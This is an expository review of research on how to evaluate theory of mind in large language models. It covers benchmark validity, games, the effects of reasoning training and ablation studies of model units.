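ToMBench scores correlated at 0.83 with MMLU-Pro scores in He and colleagues' sample. This is evidence about theory of mind only if ToMBench measures theory of mind. It might mostly measure how well a model reads a passage and picks an answer from a list, which MMLU-Pro also requires. The instructions for such tests are often nearly interchangeable. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives models a ToMBench story and question and tells them to reply with a single letter from A to D. Researchers usually run MMLU's exam questions the same way. If models differed only in how well they read and choose between options, their scores on the two kinds of test would still correlate.

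### Whether benchmarks measure what they are named for

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for this problem in 53 models' scores on 56 benchmarks. They sorted the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure, with 17 under four capability concepts (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation) and 39 under seven safety concepts, such as bias and the refusal of harmful requests. They then dropped eight benchmarks, four because the better models' scores were too close together and four because the scores depended too much on how models formatted their answers.

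They tested for convergence, which requires benchmarks for the same concept to rank the models in a similar order. They also tested for discrimination, their version of discriminant validity, which requires, for example, that reasoning benchmarks agree more with one another than with knowledge benchmarks.

Scores on benchmarks for the same capability agreed, but most of the benchmarks did not distinguish one capability from another. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with each other. Only summarisation stood apart, and this may have more to do with the scoring method than with summarising. Both summarisation benchmarks are scored by counting the word pairs that a model's summary shares with a reference summary, a method no other benchmark in the collection uses.

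Desai and colleagues found the same thing in the answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they predicted the models' answers twice, once with a single ability per model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They scored the predictions by how often they ranked a right answer above a wrong one. Separate abilities raised this score by 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. The gain was 0.062 when they paired tests of refusing harmful requests with tests of wrongly refusing harmless ones, so the method can detect a real difference.

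The worry about theory-of-mind tests is similar to one about BBQ, a test of social bias. BBQ includes questions like "Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong?" The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reads carelessly. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with their scores on reasoning benchmarks than with their scores on other bias benchmarks.

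Benchmarks can also correlate because they share a format. Desai and colleagues compared the effects of sharing a concept and sharing a format across reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. The formats were multiple choice, short answers marked against a key, and free answers marked by another language model. Format predicted the correlation between benchmarks about twice as strongly as concept did (0.275 against 0.138). When they distinguished only between model-marked benchmarks and the rest, concept had no positive effect. But every model-marked benchmark in this set is a refusal test, and all but one of the refusal tests are model-marked, so the analysis can barely separate format from concept. Multiple-choice and short-answer benchmarks also didn't form clearly separate groups. The results therefore don't show that multiple choice by itself explains the link between ToMBench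 and MMLU-Pro.

None of the study's benchmarks, all listed in its appendix, tests theory of mind. The closest is probably ConfAIde, in which the model rates how sensitive a piece of personal information is and is scored on how well its ratings match people's. The study therefore gives only indirect reason to doubt that a theory-of-mind benchmark measures something distinct. ToMBench did fail a similar check, correlating more with MMLU-Pro than with FANToM across He and colleagues' ten models. Desai and colleagues have released their data, so someone could fairly easily run several theory-of-mind tests on the same models and repeat the analysis. It would help to remove general capability from the correlations first, which Desai and colleagues didn't do. A strong general factor can hide a smaller difference between two concepts and make them look identical.

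Researchers would still have to agree on which result would support a test. Paech took EQ-Bench's correlation with MMLU as a good sign, but by Desai and colleagues' standard it counts against the test. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that researchers should write down how an ability ought to relate to other abilities before they build a test for it. For theory of mind, this would mean predicting roughly how strongly it should correlate with abilities such as reading comprehension and mathematics. Without such predictions, people can interpret almost any correlation as support for the test.

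### Matching people's answers or their reasoning

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, think that much of the disagreement about whether models have theory of mind comes from two meanings of the phrase. In the first, a model has theory of mind if it gives the same answers as people about what others believe and want. In the second, it must also reach those answers by the same kind of computation as people. Similarly, a program that looks up every product in a stored table can multiply in the first sense but not the second.

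Their other example is the mirror test, in which an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead looks in a mirror. Touching the forehead counts as evidence that it recognises itself. An engineer could build a robot that passes by raising its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot wouldn't recognise itself, but its passing wouldn't make the test useless for children.

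Hu and colleagues observe that studies reporting success mostly rely on the first meaning and studies reporting failure on the second, so both can be right. They prefer the second, partly because nobody could test every situation in which theory of mind matters. The distinction also affects how to interpret theory-of-mind scores that rise with general capability. If better training text raises scores on both science and theory-of-mind tests, it may only be supplying more ready-made answers, without improving how the model reasons about minds.

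The other dispute is whether the tests are valid, whichever meaning one chooses, because a model can answer correctly without reasoning about mental states. Suppose Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is out. A model could correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually in kitchens. Developers can also train a model on published examples that earlier versions got wrong, which removes those errors without necessarily changing how the model handles new stories.

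A model can also fail a theory-of-mind test for reasons other than poor mental-state reasoning. Ullman's story about the transparent bag of popcorn requires the model to know that Sam can see through the bag, as well as to reason about her beliefs. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes research that traced many errors of this kind to gaps in models' knowledge of the physical world. Hu and colleagues point out that people do worse on such altered stories too, although models do much worse. The wording of a story can also mislead. If the text mentions that Sam can't smell or taste what is in the bag, a reader may reasonably assume that this detail matters and conclude that Sam has to rely on the label.

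These extra demands could raise the correlation between theory-of-mind scores and general capability. A more capable model is less likely to make mistakes about the properties of plastic bags or the events of a long story, so its theory-of-mind score would be higher even if it were no better at reasoning about mental states.

### The same problem with fruit and with films

If a model reasons about minds in a general way, the subject of the story shouldn't matter much. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tests this with two sets of stories that have the same logical structure. In the first, Jason stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. The story gives Jason's beliefs about what is in each container and which fruits he likes, and the model predicts which one he will open.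 In the second, someone at a foreign film festival chooses between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90. Each film is action, romance or both, and the drawback of the second option is a longer wait instead of a longer walk.

One study tested GPT-4o on all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents, and compared its predictions with those of a simple rule-based model of human reasoning. In the fruit stories, the rule-based model predicts that a person will open the nearby box unless he expects it to contain only fruit he dislikes and thinks the basket farther away has something better. GPT-4o agreed with this model more than with simpler ones that ignored beliefs, desires or distance. The agreement was lower in matching stories about films. GPT-4o's predictions for the two sets of stories had a correlation of only 0.48, whereas a single general method should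 give a correlation close to 1.

The correlation of 0.48 may sound worse than it is. The nearby box is the right answer in 85% of cases, and when one answer is that common, changing fairly few answers lowers the correlation a lot. If a model followed the rule perfectly for fruit and got a random fifth of the film stories wrong, the correlation would be about 0.47. (This is an original calculation that treats each prediction as a simple choice, whereas Muchovej and colleagues used probabilities.) They also don't report how consistent people are across the two settings, and someone might be willing to walk 50 steps for an orange but not to wait an hour and a half for a romance film.

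The researchers then reversed the problem, telling GPT-4o what Jason did and asking it to infer what he believed, what he wanted, or both. The correlation between the two settings was 0.78 for its inferences about beliefs but only 0.18 for those about desires.

The last test checked, without comparing settings, whether GPT-4o's inferences about mental states were consistent with its predictions of actions. If GPT-4o infers from Jason's walk to the basket that he likes oranges, it should predict that he will walk to the basket when the story says he likes oranges. A model could pass with strange ideas about people, as long as it applied them consistently. But GPT-4o often explained an action with mental states that it predicted would lead to a different action. This is harder to excuse than the difference between fruit and films, and it suggests that GPT-4o was not using one connected account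 of how beliefs and desires lead to action.

The researchers tested the May 2024 version of GPT-4o in November 2024. They expected other models to behave similarly but didn't test any, so the result is weak evidence about models released since.

### Predicting someone and responding to them

Most theory-of-mind tests have the model answer questions about a character but never require it to act on the answers. *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them. In people, the two usually go together. For example, someone who knows that a colleague will be late doesn't normally wait for him at the agreed time.

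Their simplest experiment was 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always makes the same move. If the opponent always plays rock, a player should soon notice and play paper every time. A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Riemer and colleagues measured regret, the number of points a player loses by not playing perfectly:

$$\text{average regret} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r_t^{*} - r_t\right)$$

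Here *T* is the number of rounds, *r* is what the player earned in a round, and *r*\* is what the best possible player would have earned. Random play gives an average regret of about 1, because it earns nothing on average and perfect play earns one point per round.

Llama 2 70B predicted the opponent's next move correctly 96.8% of the time. If it had played the winning reply to each prediction, its regret would have been about 0.05. Its actual regret was 0.97, almost the same as it would have been from choosing at random.

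This gap is large, but it isn't clear that either half of the experiment measures theory of mind. A model can predict another rock after fifty rocks just by continuing the pattern, which language models are trained to do. Choosing the winning reply requires knowing the rules of the game and applying them consistently over a long record of past rounds. When Riemer and colleagues told a later model, Llama 3 70B, what the opponent was about to play, the model's regret was still 0.24, compared with 0.08 for a simple program that learned the game from scratch. At least part of the failure therefore comes from something other than misunderstanding the opponent.

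A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had the opposite gap. It played almost perfectly against these opponents, with a regret of 0.07, but predicted their moves correctly only 64% of the time. A benchmark based on prediction would rank it very differently against Llama 2 70B than one based on play.

Newer models are better at such games. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and language models play a version of rock-paper-scissors, with neutral letters for the moves, against programs that reasoned to different depths about their opponent. GPT-5 adjusted how many steps ahead it reasoned to suit each program and outperformed the human players.

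They also used a game in which an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. Asking models to predict the employer's choice before making their own raised the payoff of every model tested this way. Gemini 2.0 Flash's average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4, even though its predictions were worse than chance. Better reasoning about the employer can't explain that improvement, so a good result in a game isn't clear evidence of theory of mind either.

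### Mixed scores and unused abilities

One reply is that people's theory-of-mind scores also reflect a mix of abilities. *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI* (van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn, 2025) describes human theory of mind as the product of many processes that vary with the task, the situation and the person. It is closely tied to language, and children with less exposure to language, for example because of a hearing impairment, tend to have more trouble with the classic tests. People also do many everyday things out of habit. An observer can't tell whether a person opens a door for a colleague because she has thought about what he wants or because she always opens doors, but wouldn't conclude from this that she has no theory of mind.

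The reply is a good answer to anyone who demands a test that measures only theory of mind before granting that models have any, but it is a weaker defense of the correlations. The American students' theory-of-mind scores depended only modestly on verbal ability. If reading skill accounts for much more of models' scores, the same test could measure theory of mind reasonably well in people and poorly in models.

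Another reply is that inconsistent performance doesn't prove a model lacks mental-state reasoning. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) uses SimpleToM, a benchmark with separate questions about a character's mental state and what the character will do. Llama 3.1 8B identified the mental state 99.4% of the time but predicted the behaviour only 28.9% of the time. When the researchers reminded it of the mental state, its behaviour score rose to 63.2%. Since the model could already identify the mental state without the reminder, it failed partly because it didn't use that information when predicting behaviour.

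The recovery supports only a limited conclusion, because each question has two options and 63.2% is only about 13 points better than guessing. The original 28.9% was far below guessing, which means that the model consistently preferred the wrong option, and the reminder may have helped mainly by weakening that preference. Still, one added sentence more than doubled the score, so the original score was a poor measure of what the model could do. Similarly, Muchovej and colleagues showed that GPT-4o did not apply one consistent account of minds under their conditions, but they did not show that it lacked one.

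### What a better test would need

To separate theory of mind from general test skill, researchers need control questions that are as hard to read and answer as the theory-of-mind questions but involve no mental states. True-belief stories don't meet this requirement, because they still involve a character's beliefs.

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) partly addresses this question. It uses a text game in which the model and a teammate play against two opponents. Everyone in a room sees objects go into containers, and people who leave miss what happens next. At the end, one player has to name what is in a container. Before that, the model can give up half a point to tell someone the contents or ask someone about them, or it can pass without losing points. The model should tell its teammate the contents if he left before an opponent swapped a ball for a banana,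 but pass if he saw the swap.

Ackerman made the stories harder in two ways. In one version he added events that changed nobody's knowledge. In the other he kept the number of events the same but made people's beliefs change more often, for example by having someone move an object and then put it back while a teammate was outside. Among models that had to act without writing out reasoning, the irrelevant events had small and inconsistent effects, while the extra belief changes lowered accuracy. If the models' main difficulty had been reading a long passage, the irrelevant events should have lowered accuracy too.

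He also replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed. On the task of telling true beliefs from false ones, average accuracy rose from 64% to 97%, so the models understood the rules and could choose the right action. When he kept the story but asked directly what the teammate believed, the models were right 99.7% of the time. They struggled only when they had to work out the belief and act on it in one step. These controls rule out both a confusing game and a complete inability to track beliefs as explanations for the 64%.

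Information that becomes false and then true again is harder to track whether or not it is someone's belief, so this difficulty remains an alternative explanation. A closer control would require the same tracking without involving a mental state. In the story about Nadia's book, for example, Nadia could photograph the open desk drawer before going out, and Owen could then move the book to the kitchen shelf. "Where is the book in the photograph?" and "Where does Nadia think the book is?" would have the same answer. Both questions require the reader to keep the old location separate from the current one, but only the second is about a belief.

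With enough models, the scores on such controls would help to distinguish the two readings of a high correlation. Suppose belief questions correlate with general capability at 0.85. If the photograph questions correlate with capability at 0.90 and with the belief questions at 0.94, the partial correlation between belief scores and capability, controlling for photograph scores, is about 0.03. Nearly all the tracking would then come from skills that the photograph questions also require. If those two figures were 0.80 and 0.60 instead, the partial correlation would be 0.77, and careful reading could not explain most of the link. (All these numbers are invented.)

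Researchers also need to keep control scores separate from theory-of-mind scores. *Jev-ToM* (2026) compares a model called Jev with GPT-3.5 on a combination of theory-of-mind benchmarks, some of which include control questions in their totals. With the controls included, Jev scores 73.2% and GPT-3.5 scores 71.6%. Without them, Jev falls behind, with 69.1% to GPT-3.5's 70.9%. A correlation between general capability and the totals that include controls would partly reflect performance on the control questions.

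The format should vary as well. The classic design from psychology, which Desai and colleagues adapted, measures every concept with every method. Here, that would mean asking both the belief questions and the photograph questions as multiple choice, as sentences to complete, and as decisions in a game. If belief scores correlate more strongly across formats than they do with photograph scores in the same format, the test is measuring something about minds. The photograph questions also have to be hard enough that models get some of them wrong. If every model answers them perfectly, controlling for them removes nothing, and the belief scores could still reflect general skill that only shows on harder questions.

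## What happens to theory-of-mind scores when models are trained to reason

Another way to test whether theory of mind tracks general ability is to raise a model's general ability and see whether its theory-of-mind score changes. Reasoning training comes close to doing this. It sharply improves models at mathematics and coding, and developers apply it mainly to such problems, so any gain in theory of mind would be a by-product. If one ability lay behind all these scores, theory-of-mind scores should rise too, whereas flat or falling scores would be a dissociation.

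The evidence from comparing many models at once is limited. Zhou and colleagues linked reasoning training to higher social ability, but they used only about 300 questions. The general factor seemed to weaken among reasoning-era models, though there were only four.

The training uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with numerical solutions. The model makes several attempts at each problem, writing out its reasoning and then an answer. The program rewards attempts that end in the right answer, so nobody has to grade the reasoning. The training then makes the model more likely to write reasoning like that in the rewarded attempts. With enough training, models learn to write long chains of reasoning in which they check their work and try other approaches. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, used the same method on theory-of-mind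 questions, giving one point for the right answer and one for putting the reasoning and answer in the right format.

### Nine models on three benchmarks

Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five reasoning models with four non-reasoning ones in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*. The two Qwen3 pairs best isolate the effect of reasoning, because each is a single model with its reasoning mode switched on or off. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o may differ in much more than reasoning training.

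The three benchmarks were ToMBench, HiToM and ToMATO. In HiToM's stories, people move an object between containers, and the hardest questions are about where one person thinks a second person thinks a third thinks a fourth thinks the object is. ToMATO has questions about what the speakers in a conversation think and feel. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without reasoning and then with it.

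| Models compared | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o4-mini | 60.7 → 54.7 | 82.2 → 79.2 | 79.7 → 80.3 |
| GPT-4o and o3 | 60.7 → 74.7 | 82.2 → 81.7 | 79.7 → 81.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 69.4 → 54.9 | 78.2 → 74.9 | 76.3 → 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, off and on | 55.8 → 48.1 | 70.5 → 64.8 | 67.4 → 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, off and on | 58.6 → 68.0 | 73.2 → 71.4 | 75.4 → 77.5 |

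The reasoning models did better in all five comparisons on ToMBench, by an average of 2.8 points, and worse in all five on ToMATO, by an average of 2.9 points. On HiToM, they did worse in three of five. DeepSeek-R1 is clearly better than DeepSeek-V3 at mathematics and code, so if a single ability determined all these scores, we would expect it to do better on the theory-of-mind benchmarks too.

Some of these differences are too small to mean much. DeepSeek-V3 scored 69.4% on HiToM in one of the study's experiments and 66.5% in another, while Qwen3-32B without reasoning scored 58.6% and 52.5%. Most of the gaps on ToMATO are no larger than these shifts.

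The gains on ToMBench were largest for questions about beliefs, at about 6 points on average. Qwen3-8B rose from 65.6% to 83.3%. Questions about emotions also improved in all five comparisons, but by only about 3 points on average. On questions about desires, reasoning helped in three comparisons and hurt in two. A plausible explanation is that a model can often work out what someone believes from what they saw, but usually has no similar procedure for working out what they want.

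### Longer reasoning and worse answers

On HiToM, DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers were mostly very long, with lengths peaking at around 8,000 to 10,000 characters. Hard questions lead to both long reasoning and mistakes, so this alone doesn't show that one causes the other. Gong and colleagues therefore also varied the amount of reasoning. When they raised o3's effort setting from lowest to highest, its HiToM score fell from 83.8% to 69.3%, while its scores on the other two benchmarks barely changed.

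The Qwen models were tested with their reasoning cut off at a fixed length, after which they had to answer. With a cap of 1,500 tokens, Qwen3-8B's HiToM score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%, well above its score without reasoning. On ToMATO, a cap of 1,000 tokens raised Qwen3-32B's score from 71.4% to 72.8%, still slightly below its 73.2% without reasoning.

Gong and colleagues conclude that long deliberation helps with formal problems but harms theory of mind. Their limit on response length could explain much of the HiToM result more simply. They allowed at most 2,048 tokens per response, or roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English, where a model let them set a limit. Many of DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers may therefore have been unfinished. If so, a cap on reasoning would help mainly by making the model answer before it reached the limit. Counting the unfinished answers would settle this. The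 limit explains the ToMATO result less convincingly, because errors there were less concentrated in long responses.

Scores also depended on whether the models were given answer options. HiToM questions can come with a list of 15 possible containers. Without the list, DeepSeek-R1 improved from 54.9% to 69.1% and Qwen3-8B with reasoning from 48.1% to 62.9%, while Qwen3-8B without reasoning got worse. Gong and colleagues found that reasoning models often searched for ways to justify an option instead of working through the story. Going through 15 containers also uses tokens, so the length limit may have contributed here too.

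HiToM has another problem. Zhong and colleagues found that the right answer is nearly always where the object was when the first person named in the question left the room. This rule gets 95% of the questions right, and 99% of those with three or four levels of belief, without any reasoning about what the other people think. Each extra level should make a question harder, and DeepSeek-R1's scores fell from 51% with two levels to 29% with three and 20% with four. DeepSeek-V3's scores stayed about the same, at 60%, 63% and 61%, which could mean that it often relied on something like this rule. If so, its large lead over DeepSeek-R1 is weak evidence of better theory of mind.

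### Claude on altered stories

de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, reached a more favourable conclusion about reasoning. They tested Claude with thinking on and off, along with three other reasoning models: GPT-5, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. On classic false-belief stories, Claude got everything right in both modes, so those stories couldn't show any effect of reasoning.

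The difference appeared on altered stories. Newer models might have learned Ullman's published examples, so de Haan and colleagues wrote new stories on the same principles. In one, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and writes "nike shoes" on it. With thinking turned off, Claude predicted that Jake would believe the box contained shoes. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer to toys, explaining that Jake had packed the box. They gave half marks for such corrections.

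On 14 altered prompts, Claude scored 10 points with thinking and 7 without. The other reasoning models scored between 9 and 9.5. Nearly every model failed four of the prompts. In one of these, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. The flower is in plain view, so Adu should see it when he comes back. Claude with thinking labelled this a classic false-belief task and predicted that he would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of picturing the scene, but it also looks as if Claude recognised a famous test and missed the change.

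They attribute the gains to "increased robustness in finding the correct solution" rather than to fundamentally new forms of theory-of-mind reasoning. On this view, the models could already solve most of the problems, but odd wording easily threw them off. The authors offer this as a hypothesis and say that their data can't measure the size of the effect. They suggest testing it by giving the original model many attempts at each question. If it has a probability *p* of answering correctly on one attempt, its chance of at least one right answer in *k* independent attempts is

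$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model with a 30% chance of answering each question correctly would have a 97% chance of getting it right at least once in ten attempts. If training then raised its score on a single attempt from 30% to 90%, the model would be solving the same questions as before, only much more reliably.

This could also raise theory-of-mind and mathematics scores together without improving how a model represents minds. But the study is small. Claude was the only model whose thinking could be switched off, and its three-point gain came entirely from six prompts on which it went from half marks to full marks.

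### How far the two studies conflict

The tests differ enough to explain much of the disagreement. De Haan and colleagues used short stories with a misleading detail, and mostly let the models answer in their own words. Gong and colleagues used thousands of multiple-choice questions, some with four levels of nested belief, and found that reasoning models did better on HiToM when the answer options were removed. DeepSeek-R1, the only model in both studies, did well on the short stories and badly on HiToM. The interpretations are also closer than the titles suggest, because Gong and colleagues also think the models have theory-of-mind abilities, but that a poor reasoning strategy can keep the models from using them. The losses on ToMATO are harder to reconcile with a general gain in robustness.

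Whether reasoning appears to help also depends on which stories are scored. De Haan and colleagues reproduce another team's results for OpenAI's o3-mini on a set of paraphrased false-belief stories. As the model's reasoning effort went from low to medium to high, its false-belief score rose from 62.5% to 90.5% to 99.5%, but its true-belief score fell from 65.5% to 38.5% to 28.5%, so its average stayed at about 64%. The larger OLMo 2 models showed a similar shift towards the false-belief answer. The pattern isn't universal among reasoning models, since more effort raised the average of the larger o1 from 67.8% to 73%.

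Ackerman found much clearer benefits in his game about who knows what is in a container. In one task, the model must recognise its own ignorance. If it left the room while others stayed, it should pay to ask its teammate what the container holds now. No model did notably better than chance when it had to act immediately, but several recent models did as well as people when they could write first. His comparison includes ordinary models that wrote out their steps, so it shows the benefit of writing out steps more than that of reasoning training. Gong and colleagues found a smaller benefit on HiToM, where asking DeepSeek-V3 to reason step by step raised its score from 66.5% to 72.3%.

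### Training on one skill and testing another

The comparisons above can't fully isolate the effect of reasoning training, because developers trained Claude and Qwen3 to reason, and turning thinking off doesn't undo that training. A better experiment is to train a model on one subject and test it on another.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics alone also improved models on other tasks, while training them to imitate worked solutions did not. The other tasks included coding, planning and questions about conversations. None were theory-of-mind tests, so the result makes transfer to theory of mind plausible but doesn't demonstrate it.

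Training directly on theory-of-mind questions gives mixed results. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model improved dramatically on the benchmarks it was trained on but not on others. Zhong and colleagues' work suggests that flawed training questions are part of the reason. When they trained a 7B Qwen model to reason on ExploreToM, a benchmark whose questions can be answered using shortcuts, its score there rose from 62% to 94%, but its HiToM score fell from 44% to 35%. When they used OpenToM, in which they found no shortcuts, its scores rose by 3 and 9 points on two benchmarks it had not been trained on.

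They also ran the reinforcement learning without written reasoning. The model reached 78.7% on OpenToM, compared with 89.1% when it reasoned first, so the reasoning itself seems to help. The kind of reasoning may matter too. In *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues (2026) trained small models to write short if-then rules connecting what a person perceives to what they do. These rules worked better than free-form reasoning.

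*MARO* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studies transfer in the other direction, from social training to mathematics. The researchers had copies of Qwen2.5-7B play murder-mystery games, in which each player has a character and a secret history, and players talk, gather clues and vote on who the killer is. They labelled the winning side's actions as good and the losing side's as bad, balanced the roles, and trained the model on the labelled actions.

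The model's scores on mathematics and instruction-following then typically rose by 2.5 to 3.3 points, with smaller gains on tests of factual knowledge. The more complex games produced the largest gains. With step-by-step prompting, the score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 37.4% to 42.6%, and on GSM8K from 55.4% to 59.4%. A model trained only to imitate the winners of the same games scored lower on both.

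These gains are tentative. On MATH-500, 5.2 points is 26 problems. The margin of error on the difference between the two scores would be about 6 points if they were independent, but it should be somewhat smaller because both versions of the model attempted the same problems. The complex games also supplied about 50% more training examples than the simple ones, so they may not have been more useful because of their complexity.

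It is also unclear whether theory of mind produced the improvement. Finding a murderer involves weighing clues and eliminating suspects, which is ordinary deduction, and staying in character is practice at following instructions. Cai and colleagues scored social skill by the results of the games and the judgements of another language model, and didn't give the trained model a false-belief test. Training a model for equally long on a puzzle that involves no other people would help to show whether the social part matters.

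### Results on newer models

The most recent studies don't show a consistent benefit from reasoning either. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) asked pairs of identical models to choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. For example, one player might be a chef and the other a gardener, and the words might be "knife", "spade", "herbs" and "water". If each knows the other's job, "herbs" is the natural choice. If only the chef knows both jobs, the chef should choose "spade", because the gardener has no reason to think of cooking.

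Across 14 models, asking for explicit reasoning tended to reduce lucky matches, but only the most capable models used the reasoning to coordinate successfully. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded nearly every time in both of these situations, whether or not the prompt asked it to reason. Weaker models often wrote about the other player's knowledge but got it wrong. Reasoning about minds therefore seems to help only if a model can already do it fairly accurately. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that standard ways of improving reasoning don't reliably improve strategic behaviour in social settings.

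As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a comparison of theory-of-mind scores with and without reasoning for models released in the second half of the year.

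## Whether mental-state reasoning can be separated from other abilities inside a model

Training a model on one skill and testing it on another shows whether the two improve together, but not whether the model uses the same parts for both. Correlations across models can't show this either, because better training could improve separate parts at the same time.

A more direct method is ablation (also called lesioning), switching off or altering chosen parts of a model to see which abilities get worse. Neurologists have long learned from brain injuries in the same way. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes how people with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, can still do arithmetic and reason about other people's minds.

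### Single and double dissociation

Suppose researchers switch off different groups of units in a model and test it on theory of mind and mathematics each time. The scores in this example are invented.

| Units switched off | Theory of mind (%) | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 80 |
| Group A | 50 | 78 |
| Group B | 77 | 45 |
| Random units | 78 | 78 |

Group A on its own would give a single dissociation, in which damage lowers one score and leaves another about the same. This suggests that theory of mind depends on group A more than mathematics does. But the theory-of-mind questions might just be more sensitive to damage, so that almost any damage would lower that score first. Similarly, a tired person may play chess badly and still add up a bill correctly, but this doesn't show that tiredness affects a part of the brain specific to chess.

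A double dissociation adds the opposite case, which here is group B. If theory of mind were simply more fragile, damage that lowered mathematics scores to 45% should have lowered theory-of-mind scores too. The two abilities must therefore depend on partly different units, although they may share many others. The last row shows that removing the same number of randomly chosen units does little harm.

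### How a localizer picks the units

A large model has hundreds of thousands of units, so researchers need a way to choose which to switch off. One way is the localizer, a method from brain imaging. Neuroscientists scan people while they read stories about false beliefs and stories about photographs or maps that have gone out of date. The second kind serves as a control, like the invented photograph of Nadia's desk drawer. Regions that are more active during the false-belief stories are candidates for a theory-of-mind network.

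With a language model, researchers run both kinds of story through it and record each unit's activation just before the model answers. A unit here is one of the numbers that a layer passes on to the next. They then calculate how reliably each unit distinguishes the two kinds of story:

$$t = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{belief}} - \bar{a}_{\text{photo}}}{\sqrt{s^2_{\text{belief}}/n_{\text{belief}} + s^2_{\text{photo}}/n_{\text{photo}}}}$$

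For each kind of story, *a* is the unit's average activation, *s* is the standard deviation of its activations and *n* is the number of stories. If a unit averages 1.2 on belief stories and 0.8 on photograph stories, with a standard deviation of 1 on both, then *t* is about 2.8 with 100 stories of each kind but only 0.9 with 10.

The researchers rank the units by *t*, set the top ones (often 1% of the total) to zero and retest the model. They repeat this with the same number of control units, which are either random or show the smallest difference between the stories. The comparison matters because a unit can respond to belief stories without helping the model answer them, for example if it just responds to people's names. If zeroing the top units lowers scores no more than zeroing the control units, the localizer hasn't found anything that matters specially for theory of mind.

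### Arithmetic units that did more harm than theory-of-mind units

In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 16 models with 3 to 90 billion parameters, including 11 language models and 5 vision-language models. They contrasted ten false-belief stories with ten photograph stories for theory of mind, and hard sums with easy ones for mathematics.

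On three theory-of-mind benchmarks and three mathematical or visual-reasoning ones, switching off the selected 1% of units didn't lower scores significantly more than switching off control units did. On MATH, switching off the least active units lowered scores the most. Switching off the arithmetic units lowered scores on all three theory-of-mind tests more than switching off the theory-of-mind units did.

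The arithmetic units didn't matter specially for mathematics either, so this result doesn't show that theory of mind relies on units specialized for mathematics. The contrast between hard and easy sums may have picked out units that help with difficult problems of any kind, and false-belief stories are difficult for many of these models.

The selection was probably also very noisy. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers of 8,192 units, or about 655,000 units. If none of them responded to beliefs, about 1% would still pass a significance test at the 1% level by chance, as many as the researchers switched off. With only ten stories of each kind, real theory-of-mind units would be hard to distinguish from these false positives. The method can work, since an earlier study that Jamaa and colleagues built on used it to find units whose removal badly damaged language ability. Jamaa and colleagues' result is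 therefore better evidence against this localizer than against specialised theory-of-mind units.

### A tiny change with broad effects

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked for individual parameters instead of units. They estimated how much a model's errors on false-belief stories would grow if each parameter changed, using the average squared gradient:

$$h_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

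Here the gradient is how quickly the error on story *j* changes as parameter *i* changes. Wu and colleagues selected the parameters with the highest values, excluding those that were also important for predicting ordinary web text. They replaced each remaining parameter with the average of the other values in its matrix. This changed around 0.001% of the parameters, or about 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

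Altering the selected parameters lowered Qwen2.5 7B's score on Kosinski's stories from 66.9% to 43.4%, and Llama 3 8B's from 61.7% to 49.0%. The average drop across the 14 Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models was about 12 points, while altering random parameters had no such effect. This average is somewhat inflated because the researchers tried up to 25 different amounts of alteration on each matrix and reported the one that lowered the theory-of-mind score most.

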